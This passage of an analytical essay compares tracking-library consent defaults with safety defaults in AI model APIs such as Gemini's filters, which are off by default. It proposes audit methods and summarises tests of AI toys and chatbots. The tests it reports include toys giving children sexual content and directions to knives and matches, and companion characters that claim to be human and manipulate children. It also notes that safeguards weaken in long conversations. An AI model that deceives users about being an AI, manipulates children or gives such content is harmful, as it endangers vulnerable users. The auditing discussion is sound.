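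Google tells developers in its safety guidance that "the onus is on developers to apply these models responsibly". The guidance is more substantial than any that Kollnig and colleagues describe for tracking libraries. Google recommends that developers study their users, adjust the app to reduce the risks, test it (including by trying to break it) and monitor it after launch. It also suggests practical measures, such as replacing free-text input with a menu of prompts, or having the app expand an outline instead of writing an email from scratch.

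But that page could mislead developers about which filters are already running. Google writes that the API has built-in filters for problems such as toxic language and hate speech, but hate speech falls under the adjustable filters, so by default nothing outside the model blocks it. The page also gives the number of adjustable categories as four in one place and five in another. It refers developers to the terms of service but does not mention the ban on apps for under-18s, even where it advises them to research their end users. These are small maintenance errors, like the outdated link that Kollnig and colleagues found in the AdMob documentation.

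The terms put even more responsibility on the integrator for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Google holds the developer "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed" and forbids bypassing a request for human confirmation. Anthropic makes developers responsible for ensuring that their agents' actions, including those taken through browsers and connected systems, comply with its policy. The integrator is usually the right party to decide what an agent may access, but it has much less control over how the model behaves once the agent has that access.

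### What happens to the words end users type

The duty table left open whether a model supplier gains from end users' data as a tracking company does. Under Gemini's terms, that depends on whether the developer pays and where the app's users are.

In the paid service, Google does not use developers' prompts or the replies to improve its products. It keeps them for a limited period to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to make legally required disclosures. In the free service, Google uses both prompts and replies to improve its products and machine learning, and human reviewers may read them after they are disconnected from the developer's account. Google tells developers not to submit personal or sensitive information to the free service.

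That instruction closely resembles a tracking company's demand for consent. In a chat app, end users, not the developer, write the prompts, and they type in their names, symptoms and family quarrels. To comply, the developer would have to stop them or remove the information before sending the request, while the service accepts whatever it is sent. Developers may not use the free service for apps offered to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, so this problem should arise only elsewhere.

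Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, the company does not use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Developers therefore get this protection without reading the terms or changing any settings, unlike on Gemini's free service, where Google uses their content this way by default.

### A documentation table for model APIs

Kollnig and colleagues' columns can be adapted to model suppliers. Each safeguard should have its own row, because a supplier may treat age limits differently from content filters. Each entry also needs a date, because suppliers often revise their terms. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI revised its service terms and usage policies within the next eight days. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes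 the changes on teenagers and high-stakes uses as clarifications, but a developer would still have to compare the versions to find out whether the changes affect their app.

| Supplier and safeguard | Expects it of the integrator | Applied by default | Where the developer can learn of it | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no users under 18 | Yes | No | Additional Terms, under the first heading; absent from the safety guidance | 23 March 2026 |
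| Google: suitable content filters | Yes | No, the adjustable filters are off | Additional Terms and safety guidance | 23 March 2026 |
| OpenAI: parental consent for minors | Yes | No | A sub-clause of the services agreement | May 2025 |
| OpenAI: human review of high-stakes actions | Yes | No | Usage policies | 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: extra measures for minors | Yes, though the wording varies | Partly: the model is trained to refuse requests that endanger minors | End of the usage policy, then a help article | 12 November 2026 |
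| Anthropic: telling users it is an AI | Yes | No | End of the usage policy; also the help article on minors | 12 November 2026 |

Four of the six entries in the "applied by default" column are "No" because only the integrator can apply the safeguard. Google could turn its filters on by default. How likely an integrator is to apply the other safeguards correctly depends heavily on the documentation, so a missing sentence in a guide matters more than it would if they were applied by default.

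To complete the comparison, an auditor should follow each supplier's quickstart, the short tutorial that takes a developer to a first working request, exactly as written. The auditor stops when the model's first reply appears and records every safeguard mentioned up to that point, with the date and a saved copy of the page. The auditor counts links separately, because the developer Kollnig and colleagues describe does not click on them. The auditor should also check the sample code as carefully as the text, because if a supplier's sample for a chat app doesn't tell users they are talking to an AI, many finished apps probably won't either.

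OpenAI once had a more reliable way of bringing its rules to developers' attention. Until October 2022, developers had to submit their apps and wait for approval, and until that November they had to register them, according to the change history in OpenAI's usage policies. A developer who has to describe an app to OpenAI before launch can hardly avoid learning that there are rules. OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, which finds some of the developers who break the rules but does not teach the rest what the rules are. It still requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give others direct access to its models. A company that only builds a model into its own app does not fall under the direct-access requirement, and can launch without OpenAI checking whether it has read the policy.

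## Testing what the component does with nothing configured

The third claim is that the default fails to perform the duty. Suppliers' documents cannot settle this, because a guide may be out of date or omit the default. The third check is therefore to build something with the component, leave it unconfigured, and observe what it does.

The test app should be the smallest one that works. For a tracking library, this is an empty app that shows one advert or reports one event. For a model API, it is a text box that passes whatever someone types to the model. The auditor follows the quickstart, leaves every optional setting alone, and then:

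1. starts from a clean phone or a new account, so that earlier tests don't affect the result
2. records every message between the app and the supplier, with its time and contents
3. notes what the component has done before anyone touches the screen
4. changes one setting at a time and repeats the test
5. writes down the version of the library or model, because defaults change between versions

The repeat tests are necessary because a setting may not do what its name suggests. Privacy International's *Guess what?* describes a prayer app whose developer had switched off Facebook's automatic event logging. The app still sent the advertising ID as soon as it opened.

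### What ten libraries send from an almost empty app

In *The Impact of Default Mobile SDK Usage on Privacy and Data Protection*, Koch, Karl and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on ten of the most popular libraries, five for advertising and five for analytics. They first read each library's guide, but only as far as they needed to get the library working, as a developer short of time would. Their results resemble those of Kollnig and colleagues. Six guides stated that the library needs users' consent, and a seventh stated this only for iPhones. Three libraries included a ready-made consent screen. The guides commonly advised developers to start the library as early as possible, "ideally at app launch", which is bad advice for developers who have to ask for consent first.

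The researchers then built an Android app and an iPhone app for each library. They divided each app into up to four stages: creating the library's software object, recording the user's consent, starting the library, and using it to show one banner or log one event. They ran each stage for 60 seconds and intercepted the traffic with a proxy, a program that sits between the phone and the internet.

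The apps made 199 requests, 76 on Android and 123 on the iPhone, and every library sent data. Nearly 95% of the addresses the apps contacted received an identifier, along with about eight other pieces of data on average. Only one identifier in eight came from the phone's operating system, as the advertising ID does. Deleting the advertising ID would therefore leave most of the identifiers in place, though some of those may label a message or an advert rather than a person.

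Advertising libraries collected more data than analytics libraries, which surprised the researchers because showing a simple advert requires no data about the user. Unity Ads sent 40 different values on Android, while Google's Firebase Analytics sent nine. Across the libraries, the data included free storage, screen size, whether a headset was connected, and readings from the motion sensor. Koch and colleagues suspect that suppliers use such details for fingerprinting, or recognising a device by its combination of features.

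These figures come from runs in which the researchers gave consent wherever the library could record it, so they describe basic use, which is slightly different from an untouched default. The researchers repeated the test on the six libraries that can record a refusal, this time refusing consent. Only Firebase Analytics clearly changed its behaviour. It sent fewer values on the iPhone and nothing on Android, although it may have stored the Android data to send later. AdMob and Unity Ads sent the same data as before, and AppLovin sent data before the app could pass on the user's answer. AppsFlyer scrambles its data, so the researchers could not read what it sent.

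A supplier might still respect the refusal on its own servers, for example by not using the data for personalised adverts, and a traffic test cannot detect that. But the ePrivacy Directive requires consent even to read the data from the phone, and most of these libraries collect data even when the developer correctly passes on a user's refusal. Koch and colleagues conclude that the developer has to obtain consent before creating or starting the library.

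Koch and colleagues blame both suppliers and developers. They think suppliers owe their customers clear information, and that developers can't plead ignorance when everyone knows advertising companies collect data. The second point is fair but incomplete, because the researchers also concluded that none of the ten libraries enabled a developer to build an app that respects privacy. A developer who needs advertising income could not have solved the problem by picking another of the ten.

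### Facebook's defaults since 2018

Privacy International's 2018 study tested 34 finished apps and found that at least 61% contacted Facebook on opening. Elsewhere the report gives the number as 23 of the 34, which is 68%, so the 61% figure may be slightly low. For each app, the testers restored the phone to the same saved state, installed the app, and used it for up to 320 seconds while recording its traffic.

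A test of finished apps cannot fully separate the supplier's default from the developer's choices. In this case the default is the most likely explanation, because Facebook told developers in its quickstart guide that the library logged some events automatically unless they disabled it. Four days after the GDPR took effect, one developer complained that the library contacted Facebook when the app started, and asked for a fix or an assurance that this was legal. A Facebook employee replied that the developer "should not have to worry about this specific request". In July another developer described a workaround that made the app crash.

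Facebook introduced an option to delay sending the data in June 2018, but that December Spotify and Skyscanner were still using versions of the library too old to support it. In its GDPR guidance, Facebook advises developers who have no other way of obtaining consent first to switch automatic logging off in the app's configuration and switch it on again in code once the user agrees. The procedure is reasonable, but a developer has to find it, install a recent version of the library and write the code.

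When Privacy International retested the apps in 2019, two thirds no longer contacted Facebook on launch. Seven still did, including the language app Duolingo, the job-search app Indeed and two Muslim prayer apps. By October 2020, 15 of 21 apps had changed. Bad publicity evidently gets well-known apps to change, but only one app at a time.

Privacy International also urged Facebook to change the default itself. Facebook still tells developers in *Automatic App Event Logging*, updated on 2 November 2026, that the library collects events automatically. It adds that automatic logging "may be disabled" for apps launched in Korea, which suggests that it can vary the default by country. According to Facebook's *Get Started* guide for the Unity game engine, collection of advertising IDs is also on by default.

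### How many developers change the settings

In *Privacy Settings of Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps*, Rodriguez, Calandrino and colleagues (2025) measured how often developers depart from Facebook's defaults. In April and May 2024 they analysed 6,203 Android apps, each with more than a million downloads. They looked for Facebook's core library, which provides analytics and supports features such as Facebook login, and its Audience Network library, which shows adverts. After excluding apps on which their two detection methods disagreed, they had 1,693 apps with the core library and 2,897 with Audience Network, including many with both.

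The researchers first read the settings in the manifest, a file in every Android app that declares its basic configuration. They then ran each app for five minutes and read the live values every few seconds, which also catches changes that a developer makes in code or on Facebook's website.

The first four settings in the table belong to the core library and the last to Audience Network.

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Apps that set no value | Apps with the more private value |
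|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLogAppEvents | Automatic recording of events such as downloads and purchases | On | 24.75% | 17.90% |
| AutoInit | Whether the library starts as soon as the app opens | On | 84.64% | 11.46% |
| AdvertiserIDCollection | Collection of the advertising ID | On | 31.25% | 6.79% |
| LimitEventAndDataUsage | Restricting events to analytics and measuring conversions (such as purchases) | Off | 100% | 0% |
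| DataProcessingOptions | Limits on how Facebook uses and shares data, for US state privacy laws | Off | 99.76% | 0.14% |

In every row, the default is the option that gives Facebook more data or more freedom to use it. The core library's settings have existed in this form since June 2018, so developers had almost six years to change them.

In the last column, the 0% for LimitEventAndDataUsage is weak evidence of developers' attitudes, because Facebook doesn't describe the setting in its official documentation. Rodriguez and colleagues found it by reading the library's code. The 0.14% is four apps out of 2,897, but that setting exists to help with American laws and the researchers ran the apps in Spain, where a developer might have left it off deliberately. About 470 apps, or 28%, switched event logging off in their manifests, but the figure falls to 17.90% when the researchers combine the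 manifests with what they saw in the running apps.

AutoInit deserves the most attention from an auditor because it controls whether the library starts before the app can request consent. Only about one app in nine had it switched off.

### What reversing a default would change

The counts for the advertising ID make it possible to estimate what would happen if Facebook reversed the default and collected the ID only when a developer switched collection on. In the manifests of the 1,693 apps with the core library, developers had:

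- switched collection off in 124
- switched it on in 958, although it was on already
- set no value in the remaining 611

Under the present default, only the 124 apps have protection, about 7% of the 1,693. If Facebook reversed the default and nobody edited their manifest, the 611 apps would have it too, bringing the total to 735, or about 43%.

This is an upper limit if the explicit settings stay as they are. Some of the 611 developers set a value in code instead, and others would switch collection on once they noticed their adverts had become less effective. Rodriguez and colleagues' combined figures, which include settings in code, give a slightly lower result of about 38%, the sum of the 31.25% of apps that set no value anywhere and the 6.79% that switched collection off.

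So a reversed default would protect five or six times as many apps as now, yet more than half would still collect the ID. That is less discouraging if the 958 explicit settings were not real decisions, and many may not have been. A developer can copy the line from sample code without thinking, and Tahaei and Vaniea found similar samples at other advertising networks. Facebook's library has also prompted developers to add the setting. In the forum thread *Facebook v4a plugin*, a developer quotes a warning from the library that no value has been set, with advice to choose TRUE "for better advertising and analytics results". The developer also quotes a warning about consent that links to Facebook's iPhone documentation, so Android developers may not have seen either message.

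Google Play requires developers to declare on privacy labels what data their apps send. Of the developers who had explicitly switched on collection of the advertising ID, 28% failed to declare it, compared with about 30% of those who had left the default alone. This small difference is another reason to doubt that the explicit setting usually reflected a considered choice, since one would expect developers who had thought about collecting the ID to declare it noticeably more often. If many developers who switched it on simply copied a line, Facebook could raise protection above 43% over time by changing its samples and warnings along with the default.

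The same calculation gives a very different result for AutoInit. Developers switched it off in 186 manifests, switched it on in 66 and set no value in 1,441. With the default reversed, the library would not start automatically in as many as 1,627 apps, or 96%. Since a library that never starts is useless, nearly all those developers would have to write a line of code to start it. Some would put that line at the beginning of the app and change nothing for their users. But they would at least have to decide when collection begins, which most of them never do now.

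### How Gemini's filters came to be off

Google has reversed the default for its adjustable filters, which now filter less. For the first Gemini 1.5 models, Google blocked prompts and replies with a medium or high probability of being unsafe unless the developer chose otherwise. In AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out its models, developers could adjust the filters but not turn them off.

On 24 September 2024, Google announced new versions of Gemini 1.5 for which the filters "will not be applied by default" (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*). In the same release, it promised fewer refusals from the models themselves, while "continuing to uphold our content safety policies and standards". The announcement includes figures for the models' progress in mathematics and coding but none for harmful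 replies.

| Models | Filters if the developer sets nothing | Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemini 1.5 models | Block medium and high probability | Suits most uses |
| Gemini 1.5 models of September 2024 | Off | Developers can choose what suits their use |
| Gemini 2.5 and later | Off | "The model's inherent safety" |

The 2024 explanation, developers' freedom to choose, is a reason to make filters adjustable. It doesn't favour "off" over "medium" as the default, because developers could adjust the old default too. Today's explanation, inherent safety, is a reason to start at "off", and an auditor can test whether that claim is true.

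Google still tells developers, much as it did in early 2024, that the default suits most uses and that they should adjust the settings only if their app consistently requires it. Following this advice kept a filter in place then but leaves an app without one today. If a developer had never set a threshold, replacing an early Gemini 1.5 model with a later one removed the app's filter without anyone deciding to.

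Even an explicit setting may behave differently after an upgrade. In a post on Google Cloud's community forum, a developer describes a message containing obscenities and a death threat. The filters blocked it with the earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with the September version and the same settings, they rated the danger low or negligible and let it through. This is one report, and Google may have had a good reason to recalibrate the ratings. Google Cloud confirms that its filters have no version numbers of their own and can change when a new model comes out, though not for a model already released. An auditor should therefore repeat the test whenever an integrator changes models.

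Developers who look up the default may get the wrong answer. Google Cloud lists "Off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but in its instructions for sending requests directly over the web it still labels the medium threshold "(default)". Google's guide for mobile apps doesn't give the default, and its main code sample sets thresholds only for harassment and hate speech. A developer who copies that sample with a current model leaves the filters off for sexually explicit content and for dangerous content, which includes self-harm. The Gemini API's adjustable filter for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety measures) is also off by default.

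### What an unconfigured model still refuses

The comparison with tracking libraries weakens when nothing is configured. An unconfigured Facebook library sends data about every user each time the app opens, whereas an unconfigured Gemini model still has its training and Google's fixed protections. Those protections block child sexual abuse material and replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as bank account or national identity numbers. The model can cause harm only if a conversation reaches a subject that its training and the fixed protections handle badly.

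The third claim is therefore true of consent in Facebook's library, but only partly true of content in Gemini. How much the missing filter matters depends on how often the model writes something the filter would have caught. Sample code in Google Cloud's documentation instructs Gemini 2.5 Flash to "be as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample result, the strictest filter setting blocks the reply, which has a medium rating for harassment. The model had still written it, and under the default setting it would have reached the end user. These insults are harmless, but an integrator's instructions can make a model ruder or more explicit, and the default leaves no adjustable filter to catch the result.

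There is a reasonable case for Google's choice, however. Filters make crude mistakes, and those in the Gemini API score text by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how serious the harm would be. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up". When a filter blocks something, the app receives an error code instead of an answer. A teenager who mentions self-harm might then see an error message or a blank screen, which could be worse than a careful reply from the model. Developers also had reasons to dislike the old default, and the programmer Simon Willison called its removal "a welcome change".

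A test can separate these effects. With the Gemini API, a filter block arrives as an error with a code such as "safety", while a model refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the auditor can count them separately. The auditor should send each prompt several times, since the model's answers may vary, and include some longer conversations as well as single questions.

To find out what the filters would have stopped, the auditor can change "Off" to "Block none". Google describes both as letting all content through, but only "Block none" returns safety ratings with each reply. One run with "Block none" shows how many replies each threshold would have blocked. Developers who keep the default setting, "Off", receive no ratings that could warn them of a problem in their app. Google Cloud restricts "Block none" to some customers, so an auditor testing there may have to compare separate runs at different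 thresholds.

### Whether the baseline suits children and people in distress

Google's terms exclude apps for people under 18, so its statement that the default suits most uses doesn't show that it suits children. OpenAI and Anthropic offer optional instructions for younger users, which developers would have little need to add if an unconfigured model already behaved suitably for a child.

More training could not entirely solve this, because the bare test app gives the model no information about whether a child or an adult is typing, and usually only the integrator can supply it.

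An auditor can find out how much that information helps by running the same prompts in three versions of the test app:

1. with no instructions
2. with one sentence saying that the users are children aged ten to twelve
3. with the supplier's own child-safety instructions, if it offers any

If a one-sentence instruction makes most of the replies suitable, the model can protect children, and the main danger is that a developer will leave the instruction out. If serious failures remain even with the full instructions, the fault lies in the model, and the developer will need filters, a restricted menu of questions or another supplier. Tests of finished products such as AI toys cannot distinguish these cases on their own, because they show only the combined result.

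Instructions are harder to write for people in distress. A developer knows that a reading tutor is for children, but not which users of a recipe app will mention that they have stopped eating. The model's baseline behavior matters more in such cases because the developer may never have thought of the problem. The test prompts should therefore include subjects unrelated to the app's purpose.

Tracking libraries also need information about whether users are children, and their defaults protect children less well. Facebook's Audience Network library has a setting for apps used by both adults and children that limits the data it collects from children, but the setting is off by default. Rodriguez and colleagues saw no app turn it on, though they could not detect whether developers had done so through Facebook's website. They also examined 779 apps whose developers had committed to Google Play's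 rules for family apps. Only 17 contained Facebook's core library, and ten of those had advertising ID collection switched on.

### Repeating the test for other suppliers

Google's defaults are no guide to those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, or of platforms such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, which offer models from several developers. With an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, the auditor has to test the service of the particular company that runs it. For each one, the record should state:

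- whether there is a filter separate from the model
- whether it runs when the request doesn't mention it
- which categories it covers, and how strictly
- whether an integrator can switch it off without asking the supplier

"No adjustable filter" and "adjustable filter, off by default" should be separate entries. A supplier with no adjustable filter may rely on training and on fixed filters that app developers can't weaken, which could protect end users better than an optional filter that few developers turn on. Testers can tell whether it does only from the replies they get in the test.

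The auditor also has to test the service the integrator uses, because the same model can have different filters on different services. Google offers Gemini through both its developer API and Google Cloud. The developer API filters text based only on the probability that it is unsafe, whereas Google Cloud's API by default also uses the severity of the potential harm. If an integrator sets both to block only high ratings, Google Cloud blocks a reply with a low probability but a high severity, and the developer API lets it through.

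## Measuring what app developers do

The fourth check covers the finished apps rather than the component. When a supplier hands a duty to integrators, end users get only as much protection as the integrators provide. Researchers have measured how developers handle consent in large samples of apps. Tests of products built on foundation models have been much smaller, and several concern children's toys.

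### Fifteen seconds with 1,201 apps

Besides reading tracking companies' guides, Kollnig and colleagues tested what apps do. They picked 1,297 free apps at random from the 1.63 million apps they found in the UK Google Play Store. In August 2020 they installed each app on a phone, left it untouched for 15 seconds while recording which servers it contacted, took a screenshot and removed it. If the app asked for consent, they installed it again, agreed, and recorded another 15 seconds. They excluded 96 apps that showed no working screen, which left 1,201.

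| What the app did | Apps | Share of working apps |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a working screen | 1,201 | 100% |
| Contacted a known tracking server before anyone touched it | 856 | 71.3% |
| Asked for any kind of consent | About 119 | 9.9% |
| Let the user refuse and carry on | 42 | 3.5% |
| Let the user refuse analytics as well as personalised adverts | 4 | 0.3% |

At least 737 apps, or 61% of the total, contacted a tracking server and showed no consent request in those 15 seconds. This minimum assumes that all 119 apps that asked for consent were among the 856. The researchers counted any active agreement as consent, which is looser than the law, and many of the 119 fell short of the legal standard. Nearly 44% of the apps that asked offered only one answer, such as a button labelled "Accept Policy and Use App", and another 20% closed if the user refused.

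Refusing consent made little difference to tracking, even in the 42 apps that accepted a refusal. On average, these apps contacted 5.2 tracking servers before the user answered, 8.1 after the user agreed and 7.5 after the user refused. This is probably because 37 of the 42 let users refuse only personalised adverts, so the apps could still load other adverts and run analytics. The developers of 23 of those 37 apps had used Google's own consent tool, and none of the 23 apps asked about analytics. These developers had made more effort than almost anyone else in the sample, but Google's tool gave them an incomplete consent request.

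The method can both overcount and undercount tracking. The list of tracking servers includes one whose name suggests that it only checks whether the phone is online, and 9.5% of apps contacted it. Part of Android also appeared to collect other apps' analytics and send them to Google later, and the researchers could not attribute that traffic to any app. They would also have missed a consent request that appeared only after sign-up. These errors seem too small to close the gap between 71.3% and 3.5%.

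In *Bad Diagnosis*, a newer paper, 7% of medical apps asked for consent at launch, close to the 9.9% here. This gives little sign of improvement, but medical apps alone can't show whether the figure for all apps has changed since 2020.

Children's apps did no better in an earlier American study by Reyes and colleagues (2018), which Kollnig and colleagues summarise. The study found that 73% of those it tested sent personal data over the internet. US law requires "verifiable parental consent" for collecting children's data. Reyes and colleagues argued that none of these apps had obtained it, because an automated testing program had triggered the transmissions and a child could probably do the same. An auditor can apply the same argument to age checks in chat apps, because a child can also reach any chat that a program can reach without proof of age.

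### Why developers leave the duty undone

Drawing on earlier interviews and surveys, Kollnig and colleagues describe developers who depend on advertising income and have little time, little legal knowledge and little power to negotiate changes to a library with a multinational company. Many also think the risks are not theirs to deal with, like the developers Mhaidli, Zou and Schaub studied. Most tracking companies expected developers to obtain consent, so each side could believe the other was responsible.

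The remedy depends on which of these causes matters most. A clearer guide helps developers who don't know about the duty, but not those who know and need the money. One result in the app study suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Apps that asked for consent contacted an average of 3.7 tracking servers on opening, compared with 2.8 for apps that didn't ask. If developers skipped consent mainly to protect their tracking income, the apps that track most should be the least likely to ask. Apps with more trackers may come from larger companies with lawyers, or contain a library that shows a consent request by itself. The study did not test either explanation.

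There is less evidence on why companies that build on models neglect safeguards. Haste is one plausible reason. A talking sunflower from the toy maker FoloToy insisted that it was a cactus, a teddy bear or both, and FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that the company had released the toy before fully configuring it (*AI kids' toys talk about sex and issue Chinese Communist Party talking points*). But a toy maker has more to lose from a failure than a developer who forgets to add a consent screen, because parents can hear what a toy says and hardly anyone notices when an app sends an advertising ID from a phone.

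### What testers asked the toys

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four toys, but one could not stay online long enough to test. Each of the other three records a child's question, sends it over the internet for a commercial language model to answer, and speaks the reply.

The testers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on the two toys that had an age setting. One of these, Curio's Grok, is unrelated to the AI model of the same name.

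| Toy and its advertised ages | Model | Questions about dangerous objects | Longer conversations on adult topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, 3 to 12 | Unclear; the fine print names OpenAI and Perplexity AI as possible recipients of data | Refused most, but said where to find plastic bags | Stayed within clear limits |
| Miko 3, 5 to 10 | Not disclosed | Refused most, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little for one to develop |
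| FoloToy's Kumma, no age given | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default; the owner can choose another | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sexual practices in detail |

In short exchanges about adult topics, all three toys tended to avoid the question or send the child to an adult. Kumma, which was running GPT-4o at the time, failed worst in longer conversations. Once a tester had introduced a sexual topic, the bear added others the tester had not mentioned, including sexual roleplay between teachers and students and between parents and children.

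OpenAI had acknowledged three months earlier that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A toy maker that knew this could have ended conversations after a few minutes or cleared the model's memory. Miko 3 kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, and only a few prompts even in its chat mode. Murray and colleagues note that such a short memory may make the toy less engaging, so a company that wants children to keep playing has a reason not to copy this design.

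In December 2025 PIRG published results for another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children aged three and up. The bunny defined "kink" when asked and brought up new sexual topics on its own, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*. By then FoloToy had withdrawn its Kumma bear, updated it and put it back on sale. PIRG found that the updated bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kink, according to Harding (2025), *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

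PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, in November 2026. FoloToy's Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for longer, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had corrected the toy within a month of the first report, and the correction was still working a year later. Alilo had received the same warning and public embarrassment and had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" the year before, but its fix did not work, and its bunny gave sexually explicit answers again. A new toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, also gave sexually explicit answers and listed ten places to look for knives.

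Other testers have found similar problems. NBC News tested five toys in December 2025, and one of them, a plush toy called Miiloo for children aged three and over, explained how to light a match and sharpen a knife. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. It judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children and rated the risk of such toys "unacceptable".

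Some failures began outside the language model. When a BBC reporter asked a toy called My Baby Bunny to define the word "sexual", it answered that it could not help her kill herself and told her to call the emergency services. It had apparently misheard the question (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about it. A content filter might not have caught either reply, since urging a suicidal person to get help is usually right. The maker has to test the microphone, the speech recognition and the model together, as in Neumann and Singh's invented example of the workplace chatbot.

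### Which model was inside?

Testers can identify a tracking library's supplier because the phone connects directly to the supplier's server. In apps built on a model API, the phone or toy often sends the question to the developer's server, which adds instructions and settings and forwards everything to the model supplier. A tester recording the device's traffic sees only the first connection, but the model's name, the filter settings and the developer's instructions are sent over the second.

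Testers therefore have to rely on what companies say, and the companies disagree. Alilo advertises its bunny as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. It told NBC News that Curio was not a customer either, although Curio's privacy policy refers to OpenAI. FoloToy's chief executive said its toys ran partly on GPT-5, while OpenAI said it was still banning the company.

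These statements could all be true if the toy makers bought access through another company. They might also have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, or Alilo's advertising might be wrong. OpenAI's responsibility differs in each case. If the toys used its API through an intermediary, its usage policies applied and it could have blocked the requests. If they used an open-weight model, OpenAI had no requests to block. If they used another supplier's model, OpenAI's safeguards did not affect the result.

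It is easy to blame the wrong supplier even when the toy maker is open about its models. When Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear told Murray and colleagues where to find matches. It gave them detailed instructions for lighting one after they switched it to Mistral Large, another company's model. But NBC News mentions the instructions together with GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI's model produced them. In the BBC's test, nobody could establish who made the toy, although the reporters asked the website that sold it, people in the industry and companies they thought might be responsible.

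Even if researchers knew which model a toy used, they still wouldn't know which filters were in place. OpenAI told PIRG that it offers companies tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers were required to use them, or whether they did. A bad answer shows that no safeguard between the model and the child stopped it, but not which safeguards were switched on. A good answer might come from the model's training, a filter, a careful instruction or chance.

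A test can miss a fault by chance because models vary their answers. Suppose a toy gives a harmful reply to a certain question 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance of hearing no harmful reply in *n* attempts is 0.95 to the power *n*. A tester who asks ten times has a 60% chance of missing the fault, and needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Testing long conversations takes more time. Fifteen seconds with each of 1,297 apps comes to about five and a half hours, while an hour of conversation with each of 1,201 products, one after another, would take 50 days. Software could hold many text conversations at once, but somebody would still have to decide which replies were unacceptable. That is harder than scoring consent, where a screenshot either contains a request or doesn't. When PIRG's testers asked the toys about God and the Bible, for example, they got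 cautious answers that some parents would be happy with and others would not.

### What a handful of toys can show

Two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 test gave sexually explicit answers. If PIRG had picked the seven at random, the true share of such toys on the market could plausibly be from about 4% to 71% (a 95% confidence interval). The first test's result, one toy out of three, gives a range of 1% to 91%. The same calculation for the 71.3% of apps that contacted trackers gives a range of about 69% to 74%.

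Even those wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because PIRG did not pick toys at random. For its 2025 tests it chose products from well-known brands and small startups across a range of prices, which is sensible for a consumer guide but can't be used to estimate a rate for AI toys in general. There is also no complete list of AI toys to sample from. NBC News found that a search for them on Amazon returned over 1,000 products, while campaigners who examined Amazon's US site in November 2026 counted more than 50, according to Daily Voice. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since a search can return many irrelevant products, but they leave the size of the market very uncertain.

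Common Sense Media's 27% should be read with the same care, because it is a share of the outputs in a test designed to find problems. A child who mostly asks for stories about dinosaurs may get far fewer bad answers. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about kink in the way they did. The answers they got about knives and matches are better evidence of everyday risk, since a five-year-old might well ask about those.

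The tests show that companies can sell an unsafe toy despite a supplier's written rules for protecting minors. One example is enough to prove this. The tests also show that better results are possible, at least on the questions PIRG asked. They are much weaker evidence of whose work made the difference. Curio's toy may have resisted adult topics because of Curio's instructions, or because it used a different model from Kumma. Comparing Kumma before and after its update is more informative because the product is the same, but FoloToy may have changed the model as well as the safeguards.

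For a buyer, a toy's good result is evidence only about the questions asked and the version tested. A *New York Times* reporter described how a friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, although Murray and colleagues point out that this took more aggressive prompting.

### Customised chatbots and companion apps

Some breaches of usage policies can be found without using the product. In OpenAI's GPT Store, people publish customised versions of ChatGPT with a public name and description. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots labelled as girlfriends, although OpenAI's policy at the time banned GPTs for romantic companionship. This check takes only one search, and OpenAI itself ran the store. But it catches only people who advertise the breach, and would miss the same chatbot if it were called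 "Emma".

Checking whether an app discloses that its chatbot is artificial requires a conversation with the chatbot. ParentsTogether Action (2025) tested Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, using accounts registered as children's. Some characters claimed to be real humans and made up evidence for it. The researchers recorded 173 instances of emotional manipulation and addictive behaviour, a category that includes these claims and other behaviour, such as demanding more of the child's time. An app can show a notice that its characters are artificial while a character denies it in the chat. An auditor should therefore check the screen for a notice and also ask the chatbot, more than once and late in a conversation, whether it is a person.

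Researchers can also test both the labels and the behaviour of chatbots that offer professional advice. PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America examined five "therapist" characters on the same app. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave advice that could mislead or harm people, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots*.

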